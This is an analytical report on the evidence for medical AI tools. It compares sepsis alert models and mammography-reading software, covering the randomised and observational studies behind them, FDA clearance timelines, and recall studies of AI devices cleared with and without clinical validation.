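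In the TREWS study, clinicians decided which alerts to confirm, and they may have confirmed soonest for patients who were likelier to survive anyway. Nobody assigned patients to a prompt or a slow response, so the study does not show that TREWS reduces deaths, although some commentators describe it as a trial that did. Suppose, hypothetically, that the speed of the response makes no difference, and that 10 per cent of 1,000 patients with textbook sepsis die, as do 20 per cent of another 1,000 with confusing symptoms. If clinicians promptly confirm 80 per cent of the textbook cases and 40 per cent of the confusing ones, about 13 per cent of the promptly confirmed patients die, compared with 17.5 per cent of the rest.

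| Invented patients | Prompt confirmation | No prompt confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook cases | 800, of whom 80 die | 200, of whom 20 die |
| Confusing cases | 400, of whom 80 die | 600, of whom 120 die |
| Overall mortality | 13.3% | 17.5% |

Mortality is 4.2 points lower in the prompt group even though responding promptly saved nobody. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, but this removes this kind of bias only to the extent that the records capture those differences. Records may not show how puzzling a patient seemed or how busy the ward was. The bias could also run the other way if clinicians respond fastest to the patients closest to death. TREWS was running for both groups, so the comparison can't show how many patients would have died without it.

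A trial that randomly assigned wards or hospitals to use TREWS would deal with most of these problems, but such trials are rare for sepsis alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviews 11 studies, only three of which measured real-world outcomes. One was a cluster-randomised trial of a machine learning alert in Thailand. In the alert group, 68 per cent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60 per cent under standard care. Faster antibiotics may well save lives, but the case for TREWS rests on its effect on deaths, and the only evidence for that effect is the 2022 comparison.

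TREWS ran in hospitals for years without FDA clearance. MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026) reports that many sepsis tools have operated as general decision-support software without FDA review. In 2022, according to MedTech Dive, the agency clarified that software giving a risk score for a condition should be regulated as a device. In 2023, TREWS received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed the review of promising devices. The FDA received Bayesian Health's 510(k) application on 6 March 2025 and cleared the product almost 14 months later, on 30 April 2026.

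The review did not delay first use, which had begun more than seven years before the application, but it may have delayed wider adoption. epocrates' *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (2026) reports that clearance makes it possible for the federal health insurance programmes to pay for TREWS, which would make it easier to afford.

The evidence for clearance included a study of 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. Innolitics, which publishes summaries of FDA device files, reports that TREWS flagged 79.4 per cent of sepsis cases and that 11.7 per cent of its flags were correct. Staff would therefore see eight or nine flags for each correct one. Epic's first version placed a similar burden on staff at Michigan, but TREWS caught more than twice the share of cases. The comparison is rough because the Michigan figure is based on patients and the TREWS figure on flags,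 and the studies identified sepsis differently.

Later reports from hospitals that use TREWS describe lower mortality and shorter stays. These reports are not based on randomised trials, so they have much the same weakness as the 2022 study. Healthcare Brew's *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor* reports that Cleveland Clinic, a prominent customer, has also invested in Bayesian Health.

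### The Sepsis ImmunoScore

Clinicians who suspect a serious infection and order a blood culture can also order the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis. The software combines up to 22 measurements, including two blood markers of infection and inflammation, and places the patient in one of four risk categories. Because clinicians order it like a laboratory test, it doesn't interrupt them with alerts. But it can't help patients whom nobody suspects of having sepsis, and they are the ones who could benefit most from continuous monitoring.

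The FDA received Prenosis's De Novo request on 5 May 2023 and granted it on 2 April 2024, making the company's model the first AI tool for sepsis that the agency had authorised. The review took 11 months, although the legal limit is 120 days. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reports that Prenosis trained the model on 2,366 patients and tested it on 746, obtaining a ROC-AUC of 0.81.

The FDA's order also set conditions for later products of the same type. Makers must test on representative patients whose data was not used in training, show that clinicians can interpret the output correctly, and monitor performance after release. Bayesian Health could then use the ImmunoScore as its predicate, even though TREWS monitors patients continuously from 115 inputs and the ImmunoScore produces a single result on request. Even with a predicate, the review of TREWS took about three months longer than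 the ImmunoScore's. Either period may include time the company spent answering questions.

Watson and colleagues, several of whom work for Prenosis, later applied the unchanged model to 6,027 patients at seven hospitals and found a ROC-AUC of 0.82. The ROC-AUC was the same for patients enrolled in 2018–2021 and in 2022–2025, so performance had not drifted, but it ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 between hospitals. More than a third of these patients had sepsis, compared with about 3 per cent of visits in the 2026 Epic study, which makes false positives much less of a problem. The researchers calculated the scores afterwards, so the study can't show whether the score changes treatment. *From sepsis biomarker discovery to regulated in vitro diagnostics* states that the value of such tools depends partly on proof that acting on their output improves patients' outcomes.

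### How the three compare on speed

| | Epic Sepsis Model | TREWS | Sepsis ImmunoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first use | Released in 2018 | More than a decade of work in all; first use about November 2017 | Sample collection from March 2018; sale permitted from April 2024 |
| Time to update | Version 2 in November 2022; still spreading in August 2025 | No PCCP, so a significant change after April 2026 needs a new clearance | Locked model; Watson and colleagues tested it unchanged in 2026 |
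| Time to shown benefit | Not yet shown; one before-and-after study | Lower mortality with prompt response in 2022; cause not proved | Not yet shown; accuracy studies only |

Epic's model reached far more patients than TREWS, though it did not reach them sooner. It spread partly because it was built into software that hospitals already ran, and skipping independent tests may also have helped. More testing alone does not explain TREWS's better record, because TREWS also differed in its training data and in how much nurses and doctors contributed to its design.

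The Epic case is still a fair example of the rebuilding condition from the previous section. In 2021, Wong and colleagues exposed the model's faults using about ten months of the hospital's existing records. The improved version came out 17 months later, and Michigan adopted it two years after that. If a similar check before 2018 had led Epic to build something like version 2 from the start, hospitals would probably have had a dependable model years earlier.

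That depends on using the right check. Epic had tested its first version and got respectable results, but with a definition of sepsis that Michigan's researchers rejected. More tests of the same kind would have taken time without revealing the problem. Epic may also have begun work on version 2 before the Michigan study appeared, in which case less of the 17 months was spent on rebuilding.

### What local testing costs a hospital

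A hospital can't rely on validation done elsewhere to choose the right settings for its own patients. In the 2026 study, the threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend local validation before deployment.

Running the model over past records is the least disruptive way to do this. Silent deployment takes longer but shows how the model performs on live data. Staff at Mass General Brigham matched the model's inputs to their own record fields, trained it on about 250,000 past visits and then ran it silently for five and a half months. At the best-balanced threshold, it would have flagged 21 per cent of 198,494 visits and caught 82 per cent of sepsis cases, half of them at least 3.4 hours before onset.

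Clinicians received no alert for about 4,800 patients whom the model had correctly flagged, but they also avoided about 37,000 false alarms. How much those patients lost depends on whether an alert would have led to earlier treatment, and nobody has shown that this model's alerts do.

A hospital that already relies on one model has less freedom to test another silently. The four hospital systems in the 2026 study could not run both versions in the background because their staff depended on the alerts. They switched the alerts to version 2 and kept scoring patients with version 1, which allowed a direct comparison, but only after the new alerts had gone live.

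Small hospitals object that they cannot afford any of this, and Cohen's estimate of vetting costs supports them. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) lists unequal capacity to govern AI as one of the four main gaps in US oversight of hospital AI.

Besides the problem of money, a small hospital sees too few sepsis cases to measure a model's sensitivity precisely. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals, a US category for small rural hospitals, had 102 sepsis cases between them during the silent run, or about 51 each. If a model caught 60 per cent of 51 cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 73 per cent. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 370 cases, which one such hospital would need more than three years to collect, and the model could drift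 in the meantime. Sepsis is also rarer at these hospitals, so a larger share of the alerts is false. Averaged across thresholds, the model's precision was 0.12 at the critical access hospitals and 0.25 at the academic ones.

A small hospital could instead buy a product that the FDA has reviewed. The FDA requires the maker of such sepsis software to monitor its performance in real use and report it to customers, which moves some of the cost to the maker. The hospital would still not know where it fell in a range like the ImmunoScore's 0.71 to 0.84. Small hospitals could also pool their cases, but someone would have to match the records and run the analysis. Mass General Brigham's digital health department did this for the two critical access hospitals in the silent run, while an independent rural hospital would have to find a partner or pay for one.

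## Software for reading mammograms, from 1998 to the randomised trials

Randomised trials of sepsis alerts are rare, but Swedish researchers have completed a large trial of software that helps radiologists read mammograms, which are breast X-rays used to screen women without symptoms for cancer. US radiologists began using an older kind of software for the same task in 1998, so we can compare two generations of software.

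Radiologists find cancer in about five of every 1,000 women they screen. A program that helped them find one more per 1,000 would be a big improvement, but distinguishing that gain from chance takes a study of many thousands of women.

### Computer-aided detection in the United States

The older software, computer-aided detection (CAD), marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether any of them needs further tests. The FDA granted it premarket approval (PMA) in 1998. The early studies supporting it took place in laboratories and counted how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Such studies can't show whether radiologists find more cancers when they use the software in a clinic.

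CAD spread slowly until insurers paid for it. In 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5 per cent of US screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, increased its payment for CAD. By 2008 radiologists used it for 74 per cent of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

In 2007, nine years after the approval, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of CAD in ordinary practice. They analysed 429,345 screening mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which had started using CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent, and biopsies rose by a fifth. Radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before CAD and 4.20 after. MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy* quotes an editorial in which Ferris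 Hall called the study the most comprehensive so far and its results disappointing.

Only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD came from women with cancer, too few to rule out a real improvement in sensitivity. Fenton's team estimated that settling the question would take about 750,000 mammograms.

Eight years later, Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3 per cent with CAD and 87.3 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity was almost the same, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Unlike Fenton's team, Lehman's team found no increase in false alarms, perhaps because radiologists had learned to disregard most of the software's marks.

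The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD had a sensitivity of 83.3 per cent with it and 89.6 per cent without it. When using CAD, they may have overlooked cancers that the software failed to mark. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because the result comes from a subgroup, and they acknowledge that radiologists may have used CAD more often for difficult cases.

The number of false marks helps explain why CAD achieved so little. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, at best, CAD would help find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and that radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

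The one large randomised trial of CAD came ten years after the US approval. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) compared one radiologist using CAD with two radiologists working without it, in a trial of 31,057 women. The comparison was useful for programmes that employ two readers per scan, but it could not show whether CAD would help a radiologist in a US clinic who already read alone.

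By 2015 CAD had been on the US market for 17 years and was costing insurers more than $400 million a year. Fenton's commentary on Lehman's results, *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, called on Congress to end the payments. Fenton also argued that society should not invest broadly in a new medical technology until large studies prove that it works in practice and justifies its cost.

CAD had passed the strictest form of premarket review, so a lack of review does not explain what happened. Like Epic's first sepsis model, it was tested before release, but the kind of testing used missed the problem.

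### How the Swedish trial worked

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested Transpara, a program made by ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara uses deep learning, in which a many-layered network learns from example images to recognise patterns associated with cancer. It scores each woman's set of mammograms from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas for the radiologist.

In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the trial's AI group, two radiologists read the scans to which Transpara gave a score of 10 and one read the rest, as Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*. When they ran the trial's version of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian scans, it gave a score of 10 to about 10 per cent of them. At that rate, 100 scans would need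 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45 per cent.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported reading or to reading by two radiologists without AI. They later excluded 19, leaving 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Because the assignment was random, unlike in the main TREWS study, any large difference in results probably comes from the way radiologists read the scans.

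The researchers published their results in three stages, beginning with a safety check. A single reader might miss cancers that a second would have caught, so they required the AI group's detection rate to exceed three cancers per 1,000 women. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, August 2023) covered the first 80,033 women. Radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion*. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the AI group's rate was well above the required minimum, so the trial continued.

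Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues' *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, the second report, appeared in early 2025 and covered detection and workload in the whole trial. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, an increase of 29 per cent, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. An expert panel cites these figures in its position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and sees a sign of real benefit in the fact that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

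### Interval cancers

Finding more cancers at screening does not by itself show that women are better off. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so treating them brings no benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some are cancers that a radiologist missed, and others grew quickly after a clear scan.

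In the third report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, published in January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a reduction of 12 per cent. They had planned to call AI-supported reading non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a reduction of 35 per cent to an increase of 18 per cent, so AI-supported reading narrowly met that criterion, but the trial has not established that it reduces interval cancers.

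Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the control group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both. The higher sensitivity comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in that group afterwards. Chance may account for part of the difference between those two numbers. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found later, at the next screening, and others might never have caused symptoms.

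The types of interval cancer are more encouraging. The AI group had 38 that were larger than two centimetres or more advanced, compared with 48 in the control group. It also had 43 that were not luminal A, a type that tends to grow slowly, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues did not test these differences for significance. The trial has not measured deaths from breast cancer. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, said in Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* that researchers still need to study later screening rounds and cost-effectiveness.

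### Evidence from routine use in Germany

Germany's PRAIM study gathered its evidence during routine use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in the national programme between July 2021 and February 2023. The sites used Vara MG, a commercial program whose maker, Vara, employed some of the study's authors.

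Two radiologists still read every scan, as German guidelines require. The program, Vara MG, tagged more than half of the scans as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious scans to be clear, the program then showed an alert, called the "safety net". Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use Vara MG or their usual software, and a scan counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers had used Vara MG.

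After statistical correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6 per cent, without calling back more women for further tests. The safety net appeared for 2,233 scans and led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 11 scans, although the second radiologist might have caught some of these anyway. The burden was still far lighter than under CAD, which produced thousands of false marks for each extra cancer found.

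The correction matters because the program's "normal" tags were visible in the radiologists' list of scans. Some radiologists read the scans tagged normal with the AI program, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it let them enlarge all four images at once. This left more of the likely cancers in the control group, so the researchers had to abandon their original analysis. Their new analysis gave most weight to scans with a similar chance of being in either group, given each scan's radiologists and whether the program had tagged it normal.

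| PRAIM, per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back, before correction | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women called back, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction more than doubled the gain in detection and turned a higher call-back rate into a slightly lower one. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method in a "placebo" analysis, where there should have been no effect, and the estimated difference was only 0.8 per cent. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9 to 11.6 per cent, so a moderate bias could remain. Radiologists might also have chosen their software for reasons the researchers did not record.

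PRAIM involved 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers, so it provides good evidence, better than MASAI's, that such software can work in many ordinary clinics. It doesn't yet have results for interval cancers, which need two to three years of follow-up. With the software, radiologists found one more cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Lehman and colleagues had found a similar pattern with CAD, which was associated with more of these early lesions but no more invasive cancers.

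The two studies also tested different changes. The German sites added software to two human readers, while MASAI removed one of the readers for most scans. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if no radiologist had read the scans tagged normal, reading work would have fallen by 57 per cent, with detection still 16.7 per cent higher than in the control group. But radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among those scans, and nobody would have looked for these cancers under such a rule. This calculation on past data is weaker evidence for removing readers than MASAI, in which most scans actually had only one reader.

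### What the trial delayed and what it made possible

MASAI did not delay first use of the software. Beginning in April 2021, more than 53,000 women in the trial had their scans read with it. The trial did not stop others from using such products either, and the German sites were using Vara MG by July 2021, well before MASAI had reported any results. They relied on the program's European certification and on tests on past scans. Such evidence may be enough to justify adding software to two readers, where the main risks are false alarms and unneeded treatment. It is a weaker basis for removing a reader, which could cause radiologists to miss cancers they would otherwise have found.

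| | CAD in the United States | Transpara in MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of use | Approved in 1998 | First women in April 2021 |
| Early large study | 2007, after 9 years | August 2023, after 2 years and 4 months |
| Later large study | 2015, after 17 years: no gain in accuracy | January 2026, after 4 years and 9 months: higher sensitivity, interval cancers no worse |

Any programme that waited for the interval-cancer result before adopting the software lost some benefit by waiting. About 250,000 women a year attend Norway's programme, according to Larsen and colleagues. If AI-supported reading worked as well there as in Sweden, each year of waiting would mean about 350 fewer cancers found at screening. The effect on interval cancers is much less certain. The best estimate is about 50 fewer a year with the software, but the trial's confidence interval runs from about 150 fewer to 80 more.

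In return, programmes now have evidence from a randomised trial that one radiologist can safely read most scans with the software's help. Lund University notes that breast radiologists are in short supply, so this may matter as much as the extra cancers detected. In early 2026 MASAI was still the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

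Researchers disagree about how much evidence wider adoption requires. Eisemann and colleagues called for "urgent efforts" to put AI into screening guidelines before they had any data on interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues, who had such data, concluded only that programmes may consider using AI. Larsen and colleagues still describe the net benefit in clinical practice as unknown.

A similar trial of CAD could have saved a lot of money. If it had started in 1998 and taken as long as MASAI, it would have reported in about 2003, soon after Medicare increased its payments and before CAD became routine. It would probably have needed more women than MASAI. If CAD had raised detection from 4.5 to 5.4 cancers per 1,000, a trial of MASAI's size would have had only slightly better than an even chance of showing the increase. Medicare could have limited its CAD payments to such a trial, which would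 have let some women use CAD at once while limiting the cost if it did not work.

### Do trials test software that is already out of date?

MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. By the time the interval-cancer results appeared, version 2.1 had been available to clinics for about a year. One objection to long trials is that they measure a product its maker has already replaced. A programme might reject software because of faults that no longer exist, or wait years for results about a version it can no longer buy.

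Larsen and colleagues tested the update by running both versions on the same Norwegian scans, taken between 2009 and 2018. They already knew which women had cancer. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and version 2.1 to 93.5 per cent. The share of the 200 interval cancers given the top score barely changed, from 45.0 per cent to 44.5 per cent. Larsen and colleagues suggest that the newer version might find even more cancers at screening than MASAI reported, but the results give no reason to expect a large change in interval cancers.

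An update can also make individual results worse. Eleven cancers found at screening and 24 interval cancers had the top score under version 1.7 but a lower one under version 2.1. Under MASAI's rule, each of those scans would go from two readers to one. Version 2.1 also gave the top score to 963 of the women whom radiologists had called back unnecessarily, up from 774 under version 1.7. A programme therefore can't assume that a new version is at least as good as the one in the trial.

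Checking a new version does not require repeating the whole trial. A comparison on stored scans needs no new patients, and in the United States a maker can include such checks in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). But stored scans do not show how radiologists respond to the new scores, so a large change in the software might still require a new trial.

Researchers can also allow updates during a study, as Eisemann and colleagues did. Vara MG received ten updates during PRAIM, including three to its underlying AI models. The results therefore apply to a product that kept changing, as it would in normal use, but they don't show how well each version performed.

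The history of CAD is a reason not to dismiss a poor result just because the technology has since advanced. Lehman and colleagues found no benefit from CAD in a study that used only digital mammograms, even when they excluded each radiologist's first year of using the software. Earlier studies had included film mammograms and radiologists who were new to CAD, so it had been reasonable to hope that digital images and more practice would help.

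## AI devices cleared in the United States without clinical studies, and their recalls

CAD passed the FDA's strictest form of review, but most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, and many of them have no public record of a clinical study. Two research groups have examined whether makers recall devices without such a record more often.

Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) explain in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* that 510(k) applications frequently rely on bench tests and a description of the device, with no tests on patients. The maker of software that sharpens MRI images might scan a test object of known dimensions and compare the picture with one from the software's predicate, the older product the maker claims it matches. The predicate need not use AI. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US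 Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) traced 141 predicates for the AI devices cleared in 2024 and found that 50 were not on the FDA's list of AI devices.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the FDA's public summaries of 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9 per cent), stated that there had been none for 218 (24.1 per cent), and gave no information either way for the other 180 (19.9 per cent). Those 180 devices may have had no clinical study, but Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, caution that the summaries can leave out evidence that the FDA saw.

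"Clinical study" is also a broad term here, since it includes running the software on stored scans. Of the 505 studies, 193 used existing data, 41 followed patients forward without randomising them and 12 were randomised trials. The summaries gave no design for the other 259.

Studies of patients' health are much rarer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) found registered trials for only 34 of the 1,357 devices, and trials of outcomes such as death or serious illness for only three. The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because the search relied on links in the FDA's summaries.

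### Recalls with and without a reported study

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3 per cent), some several times, for a total of 182 recall events. Of these events, 79 (43.4 per cent) occurred within a year of clearance, about double the rate the researchers cite for all 510(k) devices.

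That early peak remains in the team's survival estimates, which allow for the fact that a device cleared in 2023 has had no time to be recalled in its fifth year. About 3.4 per cent of devices had a first recall within one year, another 3.1 per cent in the next two years, and 1.7 per cent in the two years after that. The comparison with other devices is less certain, because the older research followed those devices for longer, so more of their late recalls could be counted.

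Lee and colleagues then calculated odds ratios, which are close to risk ratios for rare events such as recalls. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). They adjusted each odds ratio for the other factor, for medical specialty and for whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020.

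*PROACTIVE-AI*, which describes a program for predicting recalls, also finds that the number of patients in a device's trials is the best predictor. It presents this as agreement between two independent methods. But the program was trained on the dataset Lee's team compiled, so it would reproduce any bias in those data.

In June 2026 Ren, Zheng and colleagues published *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers the same 903 devices that Windecker's team studied. Makers had recalled 43 of them. The table's first two columns of figures are counts. The last column shows the researchers' estimate, adjusted for other characteristics, of the first-year recall risk for one typical product, a North American radiology device that combines software with hardware.

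| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled | Modelled one-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% |

In the raw counts, makers recalled devices without a clinical study three times as often as devices with one. After adjustment, the risk is only about a third higher for devices without a study, and the estimates are very uncertain. The 95 per cent credible interval for the risk of recall is 1.6 to 16.8 per cent without a study and 1.2 to 12.7 per cent with one.

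Ren and colleagues also report hazard ratios, which compare recall rates, so a ratio of 2 would mean that recalls arrive at twice the rate. For devices whose summaries did not say whether there had been a study, the ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52. Because the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference. The researchers do not name the explicit absence of a study among the characteristics they associate with a higher hazard.

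They still count missing study information as a risk factor because of the threshold they chose. Their Bayesian method produces 5,000 plausible values for each hazard ratio, and they count a characteristic as a risk factor if at least 80 per cent of those values are above 1. That leaves up to a one in five chance that the characteristic is linked to fewer recalls, not more. Under the more usual standard, a 95 per cent interval that excludes 1, the chance would be at most one in forty. The looser rule may be good enough for deciding which products to watch more closely, but it is weak support for a new legal requirement.

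The adjustment could also have hidden part of a real effect. With only 43 recalled devices and more than 30 characteristics, Ren and colleagues used a technique that pulls weak associations towards 1, which can shrink a modest but real effect along with the noise. They also held constant the faults that users and makers reported after release. A device whose maker skipped testing might malfunction, leading hospitals to report the problem and the maker to recall the device. In that case, holding the reports constant removes part of the effect of skipping the test.

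### Faults that a clinical study would not have found

Hardware had the strongest association with recall among the factors in the study whose intervals comfortably excluded 1. Devices that combined software and hardware had a hazard ratio of 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66). Makers recalled 29 of these 239 devices (12.1 per cent), compared with 14 of the 664 that were software alone (2.1 per cent).

Hardware could account for most of the raw gap in recall rates between devices with and without a reported study. Suppose half of the 398 devices without a study included hardware, but only 8 per cent of the 505 with one did. This split is invented, but it matches the actual total of 239 devices with hardware. If only hardware affected recalls, makers would have recalled about 7.1 per cent of the first group and 2.9 per cent of the second. The actual figures were 7.5 and 2.6 per cent. Lee and colleagues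 did not adjust for hardware, so their odds ratio of 2.8 may partly reflect it too.

Lin and colleagues list 40 recalled AI devices with an example fault for each, and many of the faults had nothing to do with an algorithm. Lubricating grease in two scanners left marks on images of the head. Other devices had a weak battery, a probe handle that could crack or a lock that prevented scanning, and one scanner was loud enough to risk damaging patients' hearing. Some wrong diagnoses had a chemical cause, such as reagent packs that gave too faint a signal. A study of the AI's accuracy on stored scans would have caught few of these faults.

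Software faults were more common, but many were ordinary programming errors. Some products flipped images left to right, brought up the wrong patient's scan or miscalculated a radiation dose. One product had low sensitivity, which delayed diagnosis, and an accuracy study could well have revealed that. Estimates of software's share of recalls also differ. Lin and colleagues attribute 75 per cent of 113 recalls to software. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) attribute 46 per cent of 162 recalls to software, with another 23 per cent still under investigation by the maker.

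Several devices on Lin's list have identically worded fault descriptions, presumably because they are related models with a common part. A single design mistake can therefore be counted as two or more recalled devices. Statistical methods that treat the devices as independent will then give uncertainty intervals that are too narrow.

### What recalls measure

Chen and colleagues explain that in a recall, a company removes or corrects a product that breaks the rules the FDA enforces, and that the agency rarely has to order one. The number of recalls therefore depends on how many faults there are, how many of them companies find, and how readily they act.

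In the study by Lee and colleagues, publicly traded companies made 53.2 per cent of the devices but accounted for 91.8 per cent of the recall events and 98.7 per cent of the recalled units. The researchers suggest that investors may press these companies to launch too early. The companies may also have more recalls because they sell more units to more hospitals, which gives each fault more chances to appear, and because they employ more people to look for faults. The study did not adjust for the number of units in use, so it can't separate these explanations.

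Dubin and colleagues followed 28,556 medical devices of all kinds that entered the US market between 2008 and 2017. PMA devices, which normally need clinical studies, had 2.74 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times the hazard of the most serious class of recall. The researchers had expected PMA devices to have fewer recalls, and the result suggests that clinical testing is not the main influence on recalls.

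Clinical studies surely did not make PMA devices more dangerous. These devices are riskier to begin with, and companies and the FDA watch them more closely after release. Such differences in risk and monitoring can hide a benefit of clinical studies or make one appear where there is none, and they could distort a comparison of AI devices with and without studies in the same way.

Other failures never lead to a recall. A company may correct a fault in a routine software update, which Lee and colleagues could not count unless the company labelled it a recall. Hospitals may also fail to report problems. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found that more than 98 per cent of adverse-event reports on AI devices concerned fewer than five products. Most were about either a machine that identifies bacteria or a home blood glucose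 meter. Babic's team warns that these are not necessarily bad products, because their makers may just be unusually diligent about reporting. Of the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 22 did not appear in either safety-report database they searched.

Recalls of AI devices are also fairly uncommon. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)* gives a recall rate of 11.4 per cent for 45,182 devices from other specialties that the FDA cleared between 2008 and 2023, roughly twice the figures for AI. AI devices are newer on average, so some of their recalls are still to come, and most have no moving parts to break. Some of their errors may also go unnoticed, since a radiologist will find it much harder to notice that a program has begun to miss one more cancer in every twenty than to see that an image is upside down.

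The recall studies therefore give some reason to suspect that devices without a clinical study are less dependable, but they don't establish it. Of the 218 such devices, 201 had no recall by the end of August 2024. The absence of a recall doesn't show that a device works, however. The faults in Epic's first sepsis model, which no federal regulator had cleared, came to light only through an outside accuracy study, and many cleared devices have never had such a study.

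### What stricter evidence would cost in time

Lee and colleagues propose two remedies. Before clearing a device, the FDA could require its maker to test it prospectively, on new patients as they arrive. Or the FDA could issue clearances that lapse after a set time unless the maker supplies confirmatory data.

Testing before clearance would delay first use by roughly the length of the study, plus any extra review time. In 2024, according to Almarie and colleagues, the FDA took a median of 151 days to clear an AI device through 510(k) and 372 days through De Novo, a difference of about seven months. De Novo products are new types of device, so adding a clinical study to a 510(k) application would probably lengthen review by less than that.

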